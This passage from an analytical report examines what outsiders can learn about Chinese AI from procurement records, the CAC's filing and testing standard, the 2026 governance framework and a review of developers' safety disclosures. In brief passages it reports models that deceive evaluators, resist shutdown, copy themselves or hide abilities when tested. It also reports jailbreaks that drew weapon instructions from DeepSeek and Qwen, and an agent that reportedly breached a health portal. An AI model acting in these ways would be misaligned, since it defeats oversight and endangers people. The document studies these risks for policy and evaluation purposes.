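The restrictions are well documented, but the reason for them is less certain. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that US think-tank papers had alarmed senior Chinese officials and partly prompted the restrictions. The Taipei Times (2023) relays that one of these papers was CSET's *Silicon Twist* (June 2022), which used thousands of purchasing records to study the PLA's access to US-designed AI chips. The Journal also named the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

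CSET said it did not know what caused the restrictions. CNKI's official explanation, given to customers in its *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services*, was that the company had to comply with the rules on data exports.

Both explanations could be true, since officials could have used the data rules against research they disliked. But *Silicon Twist* is unlikely to have caused the rules themselves, because the CAC issued the final version only a month after the paper appeared. The paper could more easily have influenced how strictly the CAC applied them in March 2023. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's summary of the Journal's reporting, the CAC's notice that month covered procurement documents as well as patents and company registrations.

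Military research cannot explain all of the restrictions. The *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) from East View, CNKI's US distributor, lists databases on hospitals and applied medicine among those suspended. Wind's data on home sales also have little to do with the PLA, though they bear on how foreigners judge the Chinese economy.

### What ASPI found in documents after the restrictions

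The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, showed that this kind of research was still possible in 2025. Its report *The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) used tenders, company filings and job advertisements, along with its own tests of Chinese models, to study censorship and surveillance.

In 2023, Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, issued a tender for an AI system to analyse surveillance video from its roughly 2,300 existing sources. The town wanted software that would spot illegal parking and street vendors, and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. The system could pass alarms up to Pudong's "City Brain", which combines data from across the district for public security and for services such as waste collection. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, got the work.

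The tender is good evidence that local officials wanted to detect crowds automatically. It did not specify which gatherings should set off an alarm, and Ryan and colleagues could not establish how the promised automatic law enforcement would work.

They also read more than 100 job advertisements for online censors. Chinese companies now use AI to scan and delete much of the banned material, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller firms. The advertisements showed that employers still needed people to make cultural and political judgements. A company that sells automated censorship would want customers to think it works without human help, so its job advertisements are more believable than its marketing on this point.

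The Human Rights Foundation paid for the study by Ryan and colleagues, who chose subjects where AI use was changing quickly or where the risk to human rights was growing. The researchers say their cases do not represent the full range of AI use in China, so the study cannot be used to estimate how much of Chinese AI serves surveillance.

### Common errors in reading these documents

Buyers describe systems that do not exist yet, often in the language of official policy. In the Zhangjiang tender, the buyer promised to "completely overturn" manual monitoring. In the 2020 contracts, PLA buyers described nearly every vehicle as "intelligent", a quality that senior leaders had made a military priority. Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell which of these vehicles used machine learning, and found that Chinese engineers often use "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably.

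Translation adds further errors. ASPI's English version of the Zhangjiang tender lists "drying bicycles on the street" as an offence to detect, which is almost certainly a mistranslation. This error is harmless, but others could change a finding. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official text on AI *anquan* may concern accidents, cyberattacks or threats to Communist Party rule. Probasco and colleagues translated their documents with a language model, then went back to the Chinese text for the requests they analysed in detail.

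Some texts are written to impress readers. In 2020, for example, a newspaper of the Ministry of Public Security reported that Hangzhou's police system had recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Readers cannot tell from such a story how often the system picked out the wrong person. A contract award is better evidence because a buyer has agreed to pay for the product, but it does not prove that the product works.

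Officials may also write differently for foreigners. Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (2025) found that the defence ministry's English website has much less information than the Chinese one, and quotes the ministry's aim to suit the reading habits of overseas users. This is a good reason to prefer the Chinese version, but the PLA knows that foreigners read that too, and could plant false tenders to mislead them. It could hardly plant thousands, because they would also mislead the companies whose bids it wants.

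### What researchers can reach in 2026

Some of the 2023 restrictions have ended, while military sources have become harder to use.

| Source | Latest known state of foreign access | According to |
|---|---|---|
| CNKI theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks | Restored by April 2024 | East View |
| CNKI patents | Still suspended in April 2024 | East View |
| Qichacha and Tianyancha | In 2023, required a Chinese phone number or internet address | The China Project |
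| The PLA requests for bids from 2023 and 2024 that CSET studied | No longer online by February 2026 | Probasco and colleagues |
| *People's Liberation Army Daily* | Open in July 2026 | Morris |
| Air force and navy newspapers | Withdrawn several years before 2026 | Morris |

Researchers can get around some of the barriers. A virtual private network can make a user appear to be in China, and vendors on the shopping site Taobao sell documents from closed databases. The anti-espionage law makes both methods riskier for researchers who have family in China or need to travel there.

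In February 2025 the CAC published new rules on military information online that prohibit spreading undisclosed details of weapons tests, exercises and the structure of military units. Morris sees early signs of a chilling effect and argues that authoritative sources are becoming scarcer. *China's Army in 2025* (Allen, 2026) suggests otherwise, with an exceptionally large collection of primary sources from that year on the PLA's ground forces.

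Both can be right, because Morris is mainly concerned with the textbooks in which the PLA explains how it would fight, and the only authoritative one on campaigns dates from 2006. Many articles about the army's activities would not replace it, so the amount of available text is a poor measure of how much outsiders can learn.

When outsiders lose good sources, they can overrate China as easily as underrate it. Tessa Baker of CSET warned in 2023 that analysts without data might exaggerate Chinese technical advances based on hearsay. Morris describes war games in which colleagues playing China proposed early nuclear strikes on American targets, although Chinese doctrine and past behaviour are much more cautious. He blames the PLA for much of the shortage of military texts, and proposes that the US government reopen its translations of foreign military writing to the public.

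Researchers can still analyse procurement notices if someone saved them in time. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, written by CSET analysts in April 2026, quotes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province seeking a cyberattack training system that worked with DeepSeek's models. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on the company's own archive of more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020.

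A private archive preserves the evidence, but the public can't easily check it. For its 2021 study, CSET put the raw contract data on GitHub, where anyone could look for mistakes. Probasco and colleagues left references to individual requests out of their 2026 study because the documents were sensitive and no longer online, so a reader who doubts a quotation must ask them for the source. Newer collections may also be less representative than older ones, since officials have had time to remove what they don't want foreigners to read.

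## China's compulsory filing and testing of generative AI services

The Chinese government also collects information about AI models directly from the companies that make them. Since 2023, companies have had to file any generative AI service with the CAC before offering it to the public. The company assesses the service against a national safety standard. The CAC publishes a register of the services that complete the process, but the assessments are not public.

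### How filing works

The system began with recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news or products that a user sees. Rules introduced in March 2022 cover any such algorithm with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly meaning that it could influence what many people think or get them to act together. Under the article quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a company had 10 working days from launch to report its name, the type of service and algorithm, and the field of use. It also had to submit an assessment of its own algorithm and, separately, the text it proposed to make public.

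In July 2023 the CAC and six other government bodies issued rules for generative AI. Companies must now file before they launch, as Qian, in *China’s AI Landscape*, explains, so the filing works as a permit. A new model goes through four steps:

1. The developer finishes the model, because regulators do not review incomplete ones.
2. The developer assesses the service and submits its application.
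3. Regulators review the application, typically for two to five months. A company that only deploys someone else's model usually waits two to three months.
4. The CAC adds the service to the public register.

The developer runs the first test itself. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a state research institute, describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. His remarks appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published by 央广网, the website of China's national radio broadcaster, but he does not say there how often regulators make spot checks or what they find. ChinaTalk's sources called the procedures "poorly formalized and constantly changing", so two services on the register may have gone through quite different reviews.

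The CAC released its first 30 filings in August 2022, for algorithms from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Public entries for generative AI list the service's name, who filed it, and where and when. The company and the regulator do not publish the self-assessment, the test questions or the scores.

### What the standard tests

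The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is based on an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Alibaba's cloud division, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the new standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

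The label GB/T means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but in practice developers can hardly ignore it, because the drafters wrote it to support filing. The China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and propaganda, reports that a model must meet the CAC's standards before it can legally launch. CSET, which published an English translation of the standard in May 2026, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

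The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups, and sets a minimum number of test questions for each type.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property or trade secrets | 100 |
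| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must hold at least 2,000, so whoever compiles it can choose the subjects of the other 870. The standard also requires two smaller banks that test when the model refuses to answer.

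| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 marked by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A developer cannot pass the last test with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The test's questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A general chatbot has to discuss these subjects, and its answers must also be acceptable under the first test.

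A developer may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be acceptable.

For several other requirements, the assessor examines records instead of the model. Developers must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular trigger. The assessor confirms that a developer has done this by reading its technical plans and inspection records, and does not have to search the model for backdoors. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technical support centre, told Chinese state media, in remarks carried by 央广网, that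 China urgently needed routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

### What a 90% pass rate allows

A model that scores 90% on 1,000 questions has given 100 unacceptable answers. Ordinary users would probably see such answers less often, because the questions are meant to provoke them and because, under the standard, testers score the model's raw output before any filter on the company's servers removes part of it.

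The bigger weakness is that the pass mark applies to all 31 types of risk together. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that answered everything else acceptably could fail all 25 and score 97.5%, and could fail every question on four such subjects and still pass.

The refusal test makes this harder for the first two groups of risks, but a model could still pass after answering every terrorism question it should have refused. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12, and the pass mark allows 15 answers that should have been refusals.

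Every failure also counts equally, so an insulting remark about an occupation lowers the score as much as a text that promotes terrorism.

Tests of this size are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose that a model gives a seriously dangerous answer to one in every 10,000 questions of this kind. The probability that it gives none in a test of 1,000 questions is:

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90

The test would therefore miss the problem nine times out of ten. Even with a perfect score on 1,000 questions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

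Developers can also train their models for the test. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it does not require them to keep those questions out of the formal assessment. The assessment questions must be updated at least once a month, but if the developer also writes the new ones, they may closely resemble the questions it used in training.

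### What "safety" means in these rules

The drafters translated the ambiguous word *anquan* in the standard's title as "security". CSET's translators preferred "safety" in most places because they judged that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

Political content comes first on the list of risks. The group headed "core socialist values" includes harm to the "national image" as well as terrorism, violence and pornography, which many other governments also restrict. The China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped write and that sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, democratisation in Taiwan as "undermining national unity", and some academic research and public art as possible terrorism or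 extremism.

Foreign observers disagree about how much these rules reveal about Chinese developers' concerns. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, took the pledge as evidence that leading developers in China and the West agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. The China Media Project replied that 10 of the 17 companies had also contributed to the national standard, so they probably understand "safety" largely as the Communist Party does.

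The standard is good evidence of what the state checks before a launch but weaker evidence of what engineers worry about, because a company that needs the CAC's permission has to help with political control whatever its other concerns. The China Media Project acknowledges that companies have their own internal safety benchmarks.

None of the 31 types explicitly covers help with biological or chemical weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, or escape from human control. A question about making a weapon could come under terrorism or harm to health, but the test would score only the model's answer. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous but refuses to would pass that question, and so would a model with no information about pathogens. The difference matters a great deal to an outsider because retraining can remove refusals.

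The tests in the standard also consist of questions and answers. They do not measure what a model does when it can use tools and act on a computer over many steps. Many of the most serious worries about cyberattacks and loss of control concern this kind of behavior. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, even if the developer ran every test honestly.

### What the register reveals

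Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 from two of the CAC's registers. One lists generative AI services, both those whose companies trained or adapted a model and those that use another company's model unchanged. The other lists algorithms that generate text, images, audio or video.

Private companies filed most of the models throughout the period. Among state-owned firms, China Mobile had three models, China Telecom had five and the IT group Inspur had seven. Universities and public bodies mostly built specialised systems, such as CivilGPT, a civil engineering model from Tongji University in Shanghai. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had deployed seven customer service assistants. Qian found only three deployed services that resembled AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

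Qian concludes that private companies, not the state, drive Chinese AI development, and that most leading developers are pursuing commercial products instead of racing towards human-level AI. The filings are good evidence of this for public services but weaker evidence for Chinese AI as a whole, because the registers exclude companies' internal systems, overseas services and research that never reaches the public, including military research. The state probably plays a larger part in the excluded work. The systems in the military purchases that CSET studied would appear in the registers only if their suppliers also offered them to the public.

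A count of filings also gives a small university's model the same weight as DeepSeek's. Official totals are similarly misleading because many services run on the same few underlying models, so such totals are weak evidence of how many organisations can build an advanced one. Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more each month. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes how the CAC promotes Chinese AI by regularly announcing the number of registered models.

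The dates in the register are more useful. Filings of newly deployed services rose about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and those of newly developed models about six months after. Given the time regulators take, these increases fit reports that companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models and that rivals hurried to respond. Outsiders who use the dates have to allow for a typical delay of about three months.

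#### Missing versions

The largest gap for a safety assessor is that the registers list model families, not versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, "DeepSeek". Alibaba's many Qwen models also share one entry, as do Moonshot's Kimi models. The CAC intended the register of algorithms to track updates, but Qian found that only a few developers filed updates, between 2022 and 2023.

The standard requires a company to have a procedure for repeating its own safety assessment after an important update. An assessor can ask for the records, but the public cannot see them. The version that first passed the CAC's review may have been much weaker than the one the company now offers under the same name. Outsiders cannot tell from the "DeepSeek" entry whether anyone assessed V4 before its release.

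### The 2026 governance framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, written under the CAC's direction and published on 14 September 2026, covers many of the risks that the testing standard omits. It is the third edition of TC260's guidance on AI risks. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that the speed and direction of its development might exceed human control. One of the framework's five principles includes "preventing loss of control".

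The framework also discusses models that deceived evaluators and refused to shut down, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* adds that the framework recognises that an AI system could obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. Deception is a particular problem for a filing system that relies on tests, because the score of a model that can recognise a test and hide its abilities shows only how it behaves when tested. The 2025 standard has no procedure for detecting this.

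According to a commentary in OhmyNews, the framework also lists cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security among the risks of AI, and classes foreign export controls that interrupt China's supply of technology as an "inherent" safety risk. The commentary contrasts this with the debate in the US Congress, which focuses on how powerful a model is.

The framework has five levels of risk, but it is guidance and does not legally require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report the results or stop development when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

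Later rules could turn parts of it into obligations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second edition brought together leading government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and suggested that it could become a foundation for policy. China is already preparing some binding rules on agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Outlook India reports that China has also begun to draft a compulsory safety standard for agents.

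### Extensive rules and little public evidence

China regulates AI services more closely than most states. A company needs approval before launching a service, and must filter its training data, monitor the service, handle complaints and keep records that officials can inspect. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes an emerging system of duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. In it, Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety research group Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks of AI and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them. On this view, foreigners who see little public debate about AI risk in China may underestimate how much its officials are doing.

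It is harder to establish how strictly officials apply the rules. Lingua Sinica's account of visits to Chinese developers in 2026 reports that the companies themselves bore the practical burden of safety. One unnamed source told the visitor that the CAC was taking a fairly hands-off approach so that the industry could develop. This is thin evidence, but it fits the visitor's own tests, in which models from Z.ai and Moonshot were more willing to discuss sensitive political subjects than models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Strict, uniform central testing would probably have left smaller differences between the models.

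Even if the rules were strictly enforced, outsiders would learn little from them. Outsiders cannot use registration to tell a careful developer from a careless one, because every registered service has completed the same process and the CAC does not publish the test scores. The rules are also meant mainly to control what public AI services tell people in China, and they could succeed at that without producing any evidence about dangerous capabilities.

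The CAC could make the register far more informative by publishing the exact version tested, the date and the score for each type of risk. Chinese state bodies sometimes release such results. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, has published the full results of its security tests of coding models for the first time.

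## What nine Chinese developers publish about safety tests

The CAC does not publish the assessments companies file, so outsiders depend on the safety results developers choose to release. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reported how often nine leading Chinese developers had released such results. The nine were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai.

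SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 model releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 for safety disclosures, meaning published test results that a reader can match to one named model. The table combines totals from The Indian Express with timing from the Russian security news site SecurityLab in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026).

| Result of the search | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
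| Disclosure after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Disclosure, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Not in any reported group | 13 | 1.5% |

The late disclosures came a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. A result that arrives six weeks after an open-weight model's launch can't affect the decision to release it, because people will already have copied the weights. The result can still help a business decide whether to use the model.

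### How SemiAnalysis counted

The researchers collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, the news site Arab48 reported in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). They recorded when each model became public, its licence, and whether its weights were available. Then they searched model cards (the descriptions developers publish with their models), launch notes and technical reports.

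A disclosure counted only if it contained a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General claims that a developer had trained or evaluated a model for safety did not count. For example, DeepSeek writes in a public document about how its models work that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems to manage risk. These claims may be true, but they don't show how V4 performed in any test.

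The 31 releases with a disclosure and the 813 without one total 844, leaving 13 of the 857 unaccounted for. The Indian Express, SecurityLab and Arab48 do not explain the difference. The developers may have published something about safety that failed the counting rules, such as a general claim or a result that did not identify the version tested. The gap makes little difference to the finding, since counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the rate only to 5.1%.

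#### The effect of small variants

A much more important rule is that SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's result to its smaller or modified versions. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes, each in a basic and a chat version, and publishes safety results only for the largest chat version, that counts as one disclosure in 16 releases, or about 6%, even though the company reported on its most capable product. A competitor that released only one model, with safety results, would score 100%.

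Alibaba and other companies that publish many sizes of each model therefore look worse than companies that sell access to a few. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies' safety by these rates, because the companies name and divide their versions differently. The overall rate depends just as much on how releases are counted. If each of the 31 disclosures had applied to a family of ten releases, the overall rate would have been 36% instead of 3.6%.

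The strict rule is still justified, because a small model may be vulnerable to jailbreaks that fail on the flagship, and a modified version may have lost some of its safety training. Someone who plans to use the small model needs results for that model. The 3.6% figure is a fair measure of how often a user can find a result for a particular release, but a poor one of how many developers test their best models.

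### What silence proves

The review measured what companies publish, not whether they test their models internally, as Baptista emphasises in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. How strongly a lack of published results suggests that a company doesn't test its models depends on how often developers who do test publish their results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.

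- **If 10% of those who test publish,** 6 developers publish and 94 stay silent. Of the silent ones, 54 have tested, or 57%. Silence has lowered the probability of testing only from 60% to 57%.
- **If 80% of those who test publish,** 48 publish and 52 stay silent. Only 12 of the silent ones have tested, so the probability falls from 60% to 23%.

The same reasoning gives a limit on what outsiders can infer from the SemiAnalysis figures. If developers tested a share *t* of all releases and published results for a share *p*, then:

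share of silent releases that the developer tested = (*t* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 3.6%, an outsider who first assumed that developers tested 60% of releases should lower that estimate to 58.5% for a randomly chosen release with no published safety results. An outsider who started at 20% should lower it to 17%. The lack of published results for such a release cannot lower any starting estimate by more than 3.6 percentage points. The review is strong evidence that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, so it provides little evidence about how often they test.

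This limit applies to an average release. Readers can infer more from missing results when a company that normally publishes them for its main models suddenly stops, and less when publishing carries political or commercial risks. Direct reports about a company, such as the one about DeepSeek's unpublished tests, are more useful than missing results, although outsiders cannot confirm them.

A government or business can refuse to rely on a model that has no published safety tests, even if it thinks the developer probably ran some. This policy puts the burden of proof on the developer, which can easily publish any tests it ran, and nobody has to guess what happened inside the company.

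### What the disclosures cover

According to SecurityLab, only four of the nine disclosures available by launch described behavioural safety, and only three covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Behavioural safety concerns how a model responds to harmful requests and similar problems.

Developers published no safety result for 93% of their reasoning model releases, compared with 94.9% of all releases. SecurityLab cites the 93% figure in calling reasoning models the most noticeable gap, but developers do not seem to neglect them more than other models. A missing result does matter more for a model with stronger abilities.

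The Indian Express reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model, one close to the most capable in the world, with published tests covering cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control. This is the most important finding, and it does not depend on how SemiAnalysis counted variants, because a developer could have met the condition with one set of tests on one model. The tests had to cover all three subjects, so a company with a thorough cyber evaluation and nothing on biology would still fail.

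Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. It published the model's scores on two tests of cyber skills, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The restriction ended when Z.ai released the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic went further by requiring organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting software flaws.

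Z.ai also had a commercial reason to publish these scores. Governments can take a high score on a cyber test as a warning about misuse, but it is also evidence to customers that the model is good at finding flaws in software. A high jailbreak rate doesn't attract customers in this way. If developers publish mainly the results that help them sell a model, outsiders will learn more about its abilities than about its safeguards.

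### The safety results for R1

DeepSeek published an unflattering result about its safeguards in its peer-reviewed paper on R1, which appeared about eight months after the company released the model's weights. Jailbreaks worked up to three times more often on R1 than on equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*.

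This result deserves more trust than most company figures because DeepSeek had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own model's weakness. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes another awkward admission by the company, that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Such admissions are evidence that Chinese developers sometimes publish bad news, but DeepSeek published the jailbreak results eight months after releasing R1, so early users did not have them.

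DeepSeek also claimed to have dealt with the problem through a "risk control system", a filter that runs alongside the model on DeepSeek's own service. People who use DeepSeek's website get this filter, but those who download R1 get only the model unless they add a filter themselves, which anyone planning to misuse it would not do. For an open-weight model, the higher rate, measured without the filter, is therefore the better guide to what an attacker can do, though it doesn't account for retraining.

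#### Tests of the live service

The China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, tried English-language jailbreaks in late 2025 on DeepSeek's website, where the filter was presumably active. The researchers write that they easily obtained accurate instructions for producing fentanyl, anthrax, explosives and other weapons. They got similar answers from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max chatbot with a simple method that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had since blocked that method and closed the researchers' accounts after they tried just one of the prompts.

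These successes do not necessarily contradict DeepSeek's claim. A company usually measures its filter by the share of a fixed set of attacks that gets through, while an attacker can keep trying until one works. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the filter stops 95% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A filter with a good average score can therefore fail against a patient user within an hour. The company's figure helps estimate how many harmful answers the service gives overall, but for a rare and very serious harm, the time and skill an attacker needs are more informative. The China Media Project's researchers needed about five minutes. They compare this with tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, in which some unnamed models took up to seven hours to break. The comparison is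 rough because the two groups did not attack the same models under the same conditions.

The China Media Project showed that the safeguards could fail but did not measure how often. DeepSeek may also have changed the model or the filter on its website after running the tests in its paper, and outsiders cannot test the earlier version. R1's downloaded weights have not changed, so anyone can still repeat the tests on the bare model. This makes the bare model's figure, which is less favorable to DeepSeek, easier to check than the figure for the website.

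### Comparison with US developers

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers, so the 3.6% does not show that Chinese companies publish less than US ones. US companies also release small and modified versions of their models, and their rates would probably be low too if SemiAnalysis applied the same rules to them. But The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have accompanied some of their major launches with system cards (developers' documents describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards) or similar reports.

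A fairer comparison would take each company's most capable model from each year and record which safety results the company had published by launch. The leading US companies would probably do much better on this measure. Recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic cover, in some form, cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control, while no major Chinese developer had covered all three together.

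Part of the difference may come from how quickly companies release their models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai probably takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. On this account, Chinese developers keep improving their scores during the time that US companies spend on testing. The estimate fits the median delay of 42 days for late disclosures, since a company that releases a model within days has little time to finish its tests and write up the results. Interconnects adds that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is probably closer to Chinese practice than to its US rivals' practice.

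US system cards are also self-reported. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish, and outsiders cannot download a closed model to repeat them. A critic can therefore reasonably argue that a modest disclosure about an open-weight model is worth more than a long one about a closed model. But outsiders can run only the tests they know how to design and can afford, and a developer can report evidence from training that outsiders would not otherwise see.

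Extensive disclosure does not guarantee a safe product either. In September 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express.

#### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers Chinese and Western companies in the same index. A panel of independent experts grades each company. These are some of the grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026):

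| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The three leading US companies scored well above the Chinese ones, but nationality explains only part of the ranking. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher overall than xAI, and the French company Mistral came last. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, but Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms. This pattern fits China's filing rules, which emphasize what services tell users.

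A missing document can lower a company's grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), whereas the SemiAnalysis review recorded only that it had found no disclosure. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework when the Institute released the index in December 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba failed that part of the assessment, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Another part assesses whether companies have published concrete strategies for managing catastrophic risks, so a company with an excellent but unpublished strategy would still do badly on it.

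That is a sensible way to grade accountability. A safety framework sets out which test results would make a company add safeguards or delay a release, and outsiders cannot hold a company to a framework they have not read. But taking an F to mean that a company has no internal precautions is the mistake SemiAnalysis warned against. The December reviewers credited Chinese companies for some duties that the state imposes, including content labelling and incident reporting, and judged that these duties gave the companies stronger baseline accountability than Western companies on some indicators.

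### Promises and published results

Chinese developers have made public promises about safety, and outsiders can check whether they kept some of them. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Asia Financial's report implies that Z.ai still had no framework ten months after that deadline, though it had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risks.

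The 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 are harder to judge. Their promises included testing their models by simulated attack and being more open about them. A company could do the testing without publishing anything about it. The 3.6% figure cannot be used to tell whether the signatories became more open, because it covers almost six years, four of them before the pledge. SemiAnalysis could check by comparing their disclosure rates before and after December 2024, ideally for flagship models only.

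Safety tests exist, so a shortage of them does not explain the low rate. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released Flames, a Chinese-language test of whether models follow human values, in November 2023. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reviewed what had happened to these two benchmarks and a third since their launch, and found the follow-through disappointing. A single round of tests soon loses its value when companies release new models every few months.

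Developers also face little official pressure to publish safety test results, because neither the filing rules nor TC260's 2026 framework requires it. Meanwhile, the government is pushing for rapid adoption. SecurityLab reports a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A company that delays a launch for safety tests risks losing customers to a rival that launches sooner, and regulators will not reward it for publishing the results.

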